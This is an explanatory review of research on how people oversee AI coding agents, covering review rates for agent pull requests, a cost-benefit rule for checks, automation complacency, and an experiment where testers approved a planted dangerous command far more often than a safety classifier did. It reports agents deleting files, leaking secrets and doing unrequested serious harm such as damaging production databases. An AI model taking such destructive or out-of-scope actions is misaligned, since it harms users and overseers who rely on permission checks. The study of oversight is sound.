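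The type of change is a reasonable stand-in for perceived risk, since reviewers react to it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 73.6% of respondents were willing to proceed with an AI-written clean-up and 61.5% with AI-written tests, but only 19.7% with an AI-written refactor, which restructures code and is meant to leave its behavior unchanged.

The labels are less reliable. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) found that 29% of agents' documentation pull requests changed no documentation files. Some of these may have changed explanatory comments inside code files, which the researchers' method would count as code, and others may have been mislabeled. A change labeled "documentation" is therefore not always harmless.

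Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, counted review comments in AIDev. The average number of human comments per pull request was:

| Agent | Documentation | Tests | Features | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.85 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Devin | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Cursor | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Codex | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

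(Claude Code is left out because it had only six test pull requests.)

For every agent in the table, tests get fewer comments than features, as we would expect if people neglected minor work. But documentation, which is also minor, gets more comments than bug fixes for three of the four agents. This may be because almost anyone can suggest better wording, while a reviewer of a bug fix mainly has to check whether it works.

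The number of comments a pull request receives depends far more on which agent wrote it than on the type of change. Copilot's and Devin's tests each received more comments than their bug fixes did. Pooling all the agents would misleadingly suggest that people neglect tests, with about 0.15 comments per test change and 0.34 per bug fix, because Codex wrote 86% of the test pull requests but only 54% of the bug fixes, and people hardly ever comment on its work.

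Comments are also a weak measure of review. Rahman and colleagues found no comments on 90.6% of pull requests, but someone can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting.

Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features. They suggest that agents do better on well-structured tasks, or that reviewers have lower standards for documentation. Lower standards for minor work wouldn't explain why reviewers accepted only 61.5% of tests. The sample also excluded pull requests that nobody appeared to check, because it included only those with a comment or review from someone other than the creator.

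### Security and deployment changes

If people respond to stakes, they should check security changes more closely than other changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,293 security-related pull requests in the AIDev dataset with the rest. The security changes took a median of 3.92 hours to review, compared with 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the others, and received an average of 2.5 review comments, compared with 1.0.

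Much of this difference comes from the size of the changes. Security changes involved about twice as many files and more than three times as many changed lines. Siddiq and colleagues also grouped pull requests by the length of their descriptions. Those with short and medium descriptions closed within minutes, and people merged them at about the same rate, whether or not they concerned security. Security changes took longer only among pull requests with long descriptions, at a median of 16.5 hours against 5.7 for other changes. Description length is a crude control for size, partly because Codex writes much shorter descriptions than other agents. Still, the result suggests that small security changes get little extra attention.

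Configuration and compliance changes went through fastest of the security work, with a median of 0.86 hours, compared with 9.95 hours for new security features. A one-line configuration change can open a system to the whole internet, so the size of these changes is a particularly bad guide to their consequences, though reviewers may be right that most of them are routine.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, come closer to testing whether people respond to access. They studied agents' pull requests that changed both an application and the files that control how it is built, tested and deployed. Those files can determine which commands run automatically and which credentials the commands use. They paired each of these pull requests with one by the same agent that changed a similar number of files, all in the application.

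Changes that added deployment files received formal reviews more often in one dataset and less often in another. In 687 pairs from a later version of AIDev, the share reviewed was higher when the changes added deployment files, at 53.1% compared with 47.5%. In 80 pairs from MOSAIC-3M, the share fell from 52.5% to 36.2%, though with so few pairs the fall could be due to chance. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of the changes with deployment files merged without a comment or review from anyone except their author, typically in about half an hour.

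People also reviewed human developers' changes about as often when they included deployment files (73.4%) as when they didn't (72.2%). They reviewed human changes more often overall, but they don't seem to have treated deployment files as a reason to look harder, whoever wrote the change. In a separate sample, *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests only slightly less often when they touched automated build and deployment settings (67.8%) than when they didn't (71.8%).

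### Merging with no human review

The clearest difference in review rates between types of change comes from data outside AIDev. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull request histories of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' merged test changes had no human review, compared with 41% of their refactors and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by humans, the rate ranged from 8% to 14% across types.

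Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which agent changes to review based on perceived risk. Their finding is the best support in the usage records for the idea that people check minor work less, and it measures whether anyone reviewed a change at all, which is more informative than the number of comments. If their explanation is right, projects do this mainly with agents' work, since the type of change made little difference when the author was human.

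But the same mix of agents that distorts comment counts in AIDev could be at work here. If one agent writes most of the tests and its users rarely review anything, tests will look neglected. The timing of the changes could matter too, because reviewing habits changed quickly. Projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025 but only about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. The gap between tests and bug fixes may have shrunk since then. (Agarwal and colleagues note that another study found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who checked less as time went on.)

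*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out that a missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace. A recorded review may not involve a person either. In that study, 57.6% of the agent pull requests that had any review were reviewed only by other agents. Even human reviewers are often not independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person involved was the one who had submitted the work.

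All of these records begin when the agent submits its code, so they can't show whether anyone was watching when it ran commands on the developer's machine.

### A proposal to log perceived risk

Researchers could avoid most of this guesswork by asking people how risky a task seems and then recording how they check it. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose a log of this kind. For each task *t*, it would contain a trace

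D*ₜ* = ⟨s*ₜ*, o*ₜ*, r*ₜ*⟩

where s is the scope of what the person hands over, o is the oversight that follows (such as inspecting evidence or revising the AI's output) and r is recovery, meaning whether the person notices a problem and takes back control. Beside it, the researchers would record the conditions

x*ₜ* = ⟨τ*ₜ*, γ*ₜ*, π*ₜ*⟩

which are time pressure, how competent the AI seems, and perceived risk or incentive. They could then estimate how the trace changes with perceived risk when the other conditions stay the same. This would separate several of the reasons for light checking that people tend to give together in interviews.

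Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built the system. They suggest starting with students who use an AI to help answer questions about recorded lessons under different time limits. Points for correct answers and penalties for missing evidence would raise or lower the stakes.

The completed study measured only intentions. After each of seven AI answers about a video, 56 participants chose what they would do on a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI but verify its work in 58.7% of cases and to delegate fully in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust as high, they chose to keep some control in 79.3% of cases. Participants could say they would check the AI's work without having to do it, so the proposed log of actual behaviour would be an improvement.

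A quiz can only imitate low and moderate stakes. To be useful for agents, the log would also need to record what the agent can reach while doing the task, because scope describes only how much of the task a person hands over. For the developer who wants old test files deleted, the log would record a small job, a low risk rating and a quick look at the result, whether or not the laptop held credentials for the production database.

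## Is it sensible to check minor tasks less?

Checking minor tasks less is usually sensible. If an agent renames a folder badly, the user loses a minute, and few people would spend five minutes guarding against that. The reasoning fails when a person considers only the damage the task itself could do, but the agent has access that would let it do far more.

### The case for checking less

Checking minor work lightly frees time to check important work closely. Suppose a developer has an hour a day to review what agents have done, and the agents finish 30 jobs. Dividing the hour equally gives each job two minutes, which is too little for the three jobs that change how customers pay and more than most of the others need. Spending 15 minutes on each payment job leaves about half a minute for each of the other 27, but probably prevents more harm.

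Checking everything can also cancel the benefit of delegating. If a job takes five minutes by hand and reviewing the agent's version also takes five, the agent has saved no time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to AI advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They expect people to skip verification some of the time, as a strategic choice, when verifying an answer takes about as much effort as working it out. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) similarly objects to testing every agent output by default, which "creates work that many interactions do not warrant". For example, someone who asks an agent to rename holiday photos can check the result by opening the folder, without running a test.

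Most agent actions don't need to be stopped. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, and many mistakes on small jobs show up without a review, because the build fails or a file isn't where it should be. In those cases, reviewing in advance only avoids a delay. Anthropic presents auto mode as a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails.

Relying on an imperfect aid can be the better policy overall. Skitka's *Automation* reports a NASA-funded experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid could fail but their instruments could not. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events on average, and students without it to about 84. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with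 the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

The students who relied on the aid chose well if every missed event does the same harm, but badly if missing the six unannounced events does the most harm, which their higher overall score would not show.

### A rule for when to check

A check is worth making when

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance of a harmful error, d is the share of such errors that the check catches in time, and L is the loss if one gets through. The right-hand side is the loss that the check prevents on average. The cost c includes whatever else the person could have done with the time.

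Take the developer who asks an agent to delete old test files on a laptop that also holds credentials for the production database. Suppose a check costs $2 in time and interruption. The other figures are invented too, apart from the 13.6% catch rate:

| Possible loss | p | d | L | p × d × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a test still in use | 1% | 50% | $200 | $1 |
| The agent damages the customer database | 0.01% | 50% | $500,000 | $25 |
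| The same, with a weaker check | 0.01% | 13.6% | $500,000 | $6.80 |
| The same, with a very weak check | 0.01% | 5% | $500,000 | $2.50 |

If the developer considers only the task, the check isn't worth making. A 1% chance of losing $200 is an expected loss of $2, which is what the check costs, so even a perfect check would only break even. The agent's access to the database makes the check worthwhile, because damage to the database is a hundred times less likely than a wrongly deleted test but costs 2,500 times as much.

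A 50% catch rate may be too high. The programmer Simon Willison reports that in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous one. The check is still worthwhile at that rate, which is more than three times the 4% needed to break even.

A developer who skips the check may therefore be weighing costs and benefits correctly but using the wrong loss, counting the $200 that the task puts at risk instead of the $500,000 that the agent's access puts at risk.

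However, a check's value should be calculated using its catch rate for each particular harm. Reading the list of deleted files afterwards might catch most wrongly deleted tests, but it can't prevent the database loss, so it is worth about $1 however large that loss is. A check is worth $25 only if it comes before the agent connects to the database and the person can recognise what the command would do.

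The cost of review also rises with the number of checks. If the clean-up takes 100 commands and the attention needed to read each prompt is worth 20 cents, full review costs $20. That is worthwhile at a 50% catch rate, where the benefit is $25, but not at 13.6%, where it is $6.80. At the lower rate, reading prompts is a poor way to reduce the risk to the database, but that doesn't make the risk acceptable. Moving the credentials off the laptop would probably cost less.

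#### The number nobody knows

The chance of a rare disaster is the hardest figure to estimate. If the $2 check catches half of these accidents, it is worth its price as long as the agent damages the database more than once in 125,000 clean-ups. No developer can learn from experience whether the risk is that high. If the true chance were one in 10,000, about 90% of developers who had each delegated 1,000 clean-ups would never have seen an accident, and would reasonably think the task was safe.

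Public reports help only a little in estimating p. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files across 13 agent frameworks. The reports show that agents delete files, corrupt data and leak secrets in real use, but they don't include a count of the jobs that went well, so p can't be calculated from them.

L should include only losses that the job could plausibly cause. Otherwise, because p is a guess, someone could set L to the worst loss imaginable and use the rule to justify checking everything, which would leave no case for lighter checking. On the laptop, the clean-up could plausibly cause the loss because the agent looks for a way to log in and finds the credentials. In a sealed container with no credentials and no network, the same clean-up couldn't cause the loss that way, so the developer can go back to weighing $2 against $1.

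### Who pays for the check and who bears the loss

The rule gives different answers for different people, because the person who does the checking often bears only part of the loss. Suppose losing the database would cost the company $500,000 and the developer the equivalent of $20,000 in extra work and damaged reputation. At a 50% catch rate, the check is worth $25 to the company and $1 to the developer. A developer who knows exactly what the agent can access could still decide that checking isn't worth $2 of effort.

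Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formal version of this problem for AI advice. A person can accept the AI's answer or work the problem out alone. In simplified notation, a rational person accepts the answer when

A ≥ H − e / (r + f)

where A is the AI's chance of being right, H is the person's own chance, e is the cost of the effort, r is the reward for a right answer and f is the penalty for a wrong one. Rearranged, the person should do the work only when e < (H − A) × (r + f). This has the same form as the checking rule, with the cost of effort on the left and, on the right, the improvement in the odds multiplied by what depends on the answer.

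Suppose the person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and doing the work takes effort worth $1 to the person. If the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to $5, working alone gains only 50 cents on average, so the person accepts the AI's answer despite being the better judge. If the total is $50, working alone gains $5 on average and is worth the effort.

Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives. The term seems too strong when the person bears all the consequences, because it is sensible to save a dollar's worth of effort if the expected loss is 50 cents. It does fit an employee whose own reward and penalty are much smaller than the employer's.

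One experiment tested a remedy on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. A control group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence whenever they solved a picture themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence per correct answer, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only to pictures they solved themselves when the AI had low confidence.

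The bonuses affected people's behaviour far more than their accuracy. The control group accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the picture 50.5% of the time, compared with 13.0% under the flat bonus and 19.9% under the targeted one. Accuracy was 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively. Some people, most often under the flat bonus, chose to "solve" a picture and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus.

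The targeted bonus helped where people generally outperformed the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. An employer is more likely to get careful review by rewarding staff for checking the few risky actions than by rewarding every review, which may lead staff to click "reviewed" more often without paying attention. However, the experiment used pictures, and the AI's confidence showed which ones deserved effort. Developers rarely have such a clear signal about which of an agent's commands to check.

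### Do people check more when more is at stake?

This question came up before AI agents, when aviation researchers in the 1990s tried to reduce automation bias, the habit of using an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that accountability reduced the bias in a simulated cockpit. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

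An experiment in Berlin varied simulated physical danger. In virtual reality, 65 people had to diagnose the conditions outside a capsule before walking across a ramp, which could break if they got the diagnosis wrong. Everyone did the task with the ramp at two heights, half a metre and 70 metres above the ground. For 34 participants, an automated aid supplied a complete diagnosis, which the researchers had told them always to verify.

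Those participants checked more of the necessary readings at a height of 70 metres than at half a metre. Their checking declined over the session, much more steeply near the ground. Their stated trust in the aid didn't depend on the height. This is unusually direct evidence that stakes affect checking, because the same people did the same task with the same aid. But the aid never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra checking would have caught one.

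Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve difficult mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Each correct maze earned 1 cent for half the session and 50 cents for the other half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher. Highlighting the AI's proposed path on the maze, which made its answers easier to check, had a larger estimated effect than multiplying the pay by 50. So making answers easier to check may prevent more errors than raising the stakes, at least in a maze, where a person can see whether the path crosses a wall.

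#### Recent experiments with AI advice

In *Thinking Fast Slow and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set to be right on some and wrong on others. In their third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The others got no bonuses or feedback.

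Among people who consulted the AI when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. When it was right, the share who followed it also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so people had become better at telling good advice from bad. This is the best evidence here that higher stakes improve error detection, but pay and feedback came together, so either might explain the improvement. Developers usually lack such feedback because they don't find out after each approval whether the command was safe.

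Most people who consulted the AI when it was wrong followed its answer, even with pay and feedback. The rewarded group got 45.5% right on puzzles where the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without AI.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, isolated the effect of stakes more cleanly. They asked participants about small visual details in films, which the study's AI nearly always got wrong, and let them decline to answer. Some participants had nothing at stake. Others gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

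In an experiment with 843 people, with a reminder of the stakes before every question, the money had modest effects on those who could ask the AI:

- They asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27.
- They answered 16% of questions correctly, up from 11%.
- They declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%. Without AI, people facing the same stakes declined 41% of the time.

People may have answered more accurately because they asked the AI less often, since its advice was nearly always wrong. A further experiment with 853 people makes that explanation less likely. The advice appeared automatically, but the stakes still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have disregarded more of it. They may have recognised particular errors, but general suspicion of the AI would have produced the same improvement.

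Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes did not significantly improve accuracy. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented disease in images of virtual creatures, helped by an AI that was wrong about 12 of the 40 images. One group believed that the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus depended on their accuracy. The other believed that the disease was life-threatening and that the bonus was £4.50. The second group took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

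In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick with a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Each additional standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds (odds ratio 3.09). In the high-stakes group, the estimated odds ratio was 0.32 times as large, or about 1, so extra time seems not to have helped. Johnson goes further and describes people as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

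The difference in stakes may not explain the result. Both groups rated the importance of the diagnosis at a median of 5 out of 5, so the life-threatening version may not have felt more important. The high-stakes group also needed 90% accuracy to earn the full bonus, while the other group needed 75%. The harder target could have made people anxious or led them to hope that the AI knew better.

#### More effort, and sometimes better detection

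People respond to stakes, so the rule describes their behaviour at least roughly. Higher stakes increase effort more reliably than they improve detection. Detection improved only partly, and only when people could recognise a mistake or learned from feedback, as in the mazes and puzzles. In Johnson's experiment, where people had little basis for trusting their own judgement over the AI's, extra effort didn't help. In terms of the rule, higher stakes make people willing to accept a larger c, but d also depends on what they know and what they can see on the screen.

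These experiments also differ from overseeing an agent in two important ways. The wrong answers were common, whereas the database accident in the invented example happens once in 10,000 jobs, so someone watching for it could go years without seeing one. The sums at stake were also small, and larger losses might produce stronger effects.

Most importantly, the researchers told participants what was at stake, whereas the developer deleting test files isn't told. Someone could check every task as carefully as its known stakes warrant and still leave the database unprotected, because the prompt mentions only test files.

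### When perceived importance is a good guide

A person's sense of how much a task matters is a good guide to how closely to check it when the agent can't do much beyond the task. If an agent builds a prototype in a sandbox with no credentials and no network, the worst outcome is roughly a bad prototype. The developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they reviewed prototypes lightly chose sensibly if their agents were restricted in this way.

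Checking minor tasks less also works better when mistakes are easy to see, because even a quick look then catches most of them. In another of Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, the display highlighted where the AI's path went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. Agents' mistakes are often less obvious, like the silent defects that most participants missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

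How people check affects which mistakes they can see. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that when researchers who program described how they check AI-written code, 52.8% mentioned running it to see that it worked, 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 7.5% mentioned comparing its output with an earlier result. They may do more than they mention. Running the code exposes a crash but may not expose a wrong statistic, and a script can overwrite a file in another folder without producing an error.

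The remaining condition is that mistakes are easy to reverse. If a developer can restore yesterday's version in a minute, a mistake does little harm, and waiting to see whether anything breaks may be better than checking. But someone has to notice the mistake while the old version still exists. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can recover a table that disappears tonight, but it may not be able to recover one that an agent has been corrupting slightly every night for two months. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail or publishing a password, can't be undone by restoring an earlier version. A leaked password can be replaced, but only after someone learns that it leaked.

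*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces much of the trouble to agents having too little information about their effects on files and too little control over them. It proposes moving both into the filesystem, which stores and organises a computer's files. If the filesystem recorded each change and could undo it, light checking would be sensible for more tasks, though undoing changes couldn't recall data that had already left the machine.

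A task's perceived importance is a poor guide to risk when the danger comes from how the user's computer is set up. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which describes a game about approving commands, discusses a request to read `.zshrc`, a file of personal settings for the command line. Reading it is harmless if it contains only shortcuts, but many developers also store access keys there, and for them the same command gives the agent those keys. This risk is the same whether the agent is fixing a typo or rebuilding a payment system.

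A developer working on an important product may make the opposite mistake and read every command that an agent runs in a disposable container, where hardly any of them could do lasting damage. The finished code deserves careful review because the product matters, but most of the commands don't. The time would be better spent checking a trivial clean-up task that runs on a laptop with database credentials.

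## Does repeated approval dull attention whatever the stakes?

Repeated approval probably dulls attention even on important work, though low stakes seem to speed up the decline. People may therefore check minor tasks lightly because nothing has gone wrong lately, rather than because the tasks seem minor.

The two explanations are easy to confuse because people give agents so much minor work. Suppose a developer has an agent delete old test files every Friday, and after a year approves everything without reading it. Perhaps test files don't seem important, or perhaps 50 uneventful Fridays have made reading feel pointless. What the developer does on Monday, when the same agent changes how customers pay, would help to tell these apart. If perceived stakes drive the checking, the developer will read Monday's changes closely. If the agent's record drives it, the developer will skim those too,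 and will start reading again only after something breaks. (Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did catch more silent defects straight after a visible failure, but the numbers were tiny.)

### What could make attention fade

Psychologists have several names for lapses like this, and each has a different cause:

- *Automation complacency* comes from a system's good record. The developer stops reading the agent's commands because the last 50 clean-ups went well.
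- *Automation bias* comes from having an automated cue to rely on. The developer reads the agent's summary and doesn't open the folder.
- *Habituation* is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. The developer has seen the permission prompt so often that it barely registers.
- The *vigilance decrement* is the decline of attention over a long watch. The developer reads carefully for ten minutes but not in the third hour.

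A break should help with the vigilance decrement, and a prompt that looks different should help with habituation. Complacency should ease when the system visibly fails. Automation bias doesn't require repetition, since a person can trust a summary the first time they see one. All four could contribute to the same careless approval.

### A predictable system is enough

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share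 alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed consistently were substantially worse than the other group at noticing its failures. Time spent watching can't alone explain this, because it was the same for both groups. Some people in the consistent group had a routine that was always poor, so a predictable record may dull attention even when it is bad.

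The effect depended on people having other things to do. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Developers rarely give an agent their whole attention, since they delegate so they can do something else, and Anthropic notes that permission prompts often arrive in the middle of a project. This could be another reason minor tasks get less attention. A developer may watch an agent change payment code, but write e-mails while it tidies a folder. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't vary how important the monitoring was.

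*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the flight experiment in which students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid may have stopped watching the instruments because the aid had been working, which would be complacency. Or they may have taken the lack of an alert to mean that all was well, which would be automation bias. The number of missed events doesn't distinguish the two.

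The participants were student volunteers on a basic simulator, though Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) still treated the result as a warning about cockpit design. The analogy with agents is also loose because a gauge can enter its red zone unnoticed, whereas a permission prompt stops the work until somebody answers it. That person may still answer without reading the command.

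### People miss what they rarely see

Someone who approves an agent's commands will seldom see a dangerous one, and people often miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched simulated luggage for target objects. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, their miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The database accident in the invented clean-up example is rarer still, at one in 10,000 jobs.

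The rarity of targets seems to affect how readily people report one more than how well they can recognise one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people wanted far more evidence (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), while their sensitivity barely changed. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results.

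#### How rarity and low stakes combine

Signal detection theory, the framework behind these two quantities, also shows how rarity and perceived stakes interact. To keep average losses as low as possible, a person should refuse a command when

Λ > ((1 − q) / q) × (F / M)

where Λ is how many times likelier the command is to look this suspicious if it is dangerous than if it is safe, q is the share of commands that are dangerous, F is the cost of refusing a safe command, and M is the cost of approving a dangerous one. Rare dangers make the right-hand side larger, and so does a small M, so both make a person slower to refuse.

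Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous and refusing a safe one wastes $1 of time. Suppose also that safe commands score 0 on average for how suspicious they look and dangerous ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A person who followed the rule would get these results:

| What the person thinks a dangerous command would cost | Dangerous commands missed | Safe commands refused |
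|---|---|---|
| $99 | 16% | 16% |
| $13.40 | 50% | 2% |
| $1.80 | 84% | 0.1% |

The person is equally good at recognising danger in every row. Only the perceived stakes change, and as they fall, the share of dangerous commands missed rises from 16% to 84%. A long run of safe commands would have a similar effect by lowering the person's estimate of q. Both explanations can be true at once, because someone who thinks little is at stake and hasn't seen a problem for months has two reasons to approve a suspicious command.

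Missing rare dangers may therefore be a sensible policy, but only if the person has M right.

People don't necessarily follow the rule, and some misses may not involve any judgement. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A developer whose mind has wandered isn't weighing any evidence about a command, so they might be no more likely to catch one that looks more suspicious.

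#### Do high stakes protect people?

Higher stakes reduce the loss of attention somewhat, but they don't prevent it. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three possible targets, some rarer than others. When the rarer targets earned more points towards a £25 lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Earlier experiments disagree about whether reward helps, and a chance of winning £25 is a poor proxy for the risk of a serious loss.

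Breast cancer screening has much higher stakes. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the session. The session differed from normal work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but neither expertise nor the importance of the work prevented it. Caruso and colleagues likewise found no sign that professionals are less affected than novices.

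The Berlin experiment with the virtual ramp varied the stakes and followed the same people over time. Checking declined much more steeply near the ground, where the stakes were low, which is the most direct evidence that repetition and low stakes reinforce each other.

Laboratory search tasks may overstate the problem for people who approve commands. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Since most trials contain no target, this feedback repeatedly confirms "nothing there" as the right answer. Developers aren't told whether they were right to approve a command, although they may assume so if the session continues normally. Feedback accompanied better detection in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but the AI's wrong answers were common, so people were regularly reminded that it could be wrong.

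### One dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly tested attention to permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

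Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). They overlapped as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the classifier and also having the testers approve every action would have blocked only six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that the classifier still missed 11%.

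#### Did the prompts wear people down?

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder to recognise. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation, and Anthropic interprets its users' 97% approval rate the same way.

But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Repetition within the session can explain why the share they rejected fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it was so low to begin with. The testers may have already learned to click through prompts in earlier work, failed to recognise what the commands would do, or felt that nothing was at stake.

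The fall has other possible explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same person over time. People who approve everything quickly might also be more likely to reach the 50th prompt than people who read, in which case the later group would have included more careless people from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command. Tiredness or wanting to finish could also have contributed.

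The testers may have seen the stakes as low throughout, since they worked in an environment built for the study and a deleted database would not have been theirs. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The study had no high-stakes group. It would have been useful to tell a random half of the testers that the environment was connected to a live service, and see whether they blocked more commands at the start and whether their blocking fell more slowly.

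Harmful actions do get through manual approval in real projects. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would widen the gap. The figures don't show whether the person had stopped reading the commands or had read and misunderstood them.

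### Do reviewers relax as they gain experience?

A session with a test agent lasts hours at most. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a slower change in people who review agents' pull requests on GitHub. From the AIDev dataset, they took the 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews between them over seven months in 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and divided the pooled reviews into tenths, from least to most experienced:

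| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The contrast is largest between the first and last tenths. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for 20%.

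Yu and colleagues tested several explanations other than declining attention. The pull requests didn't get smaller over time. Approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that approval rose only because agents improved with each new release.

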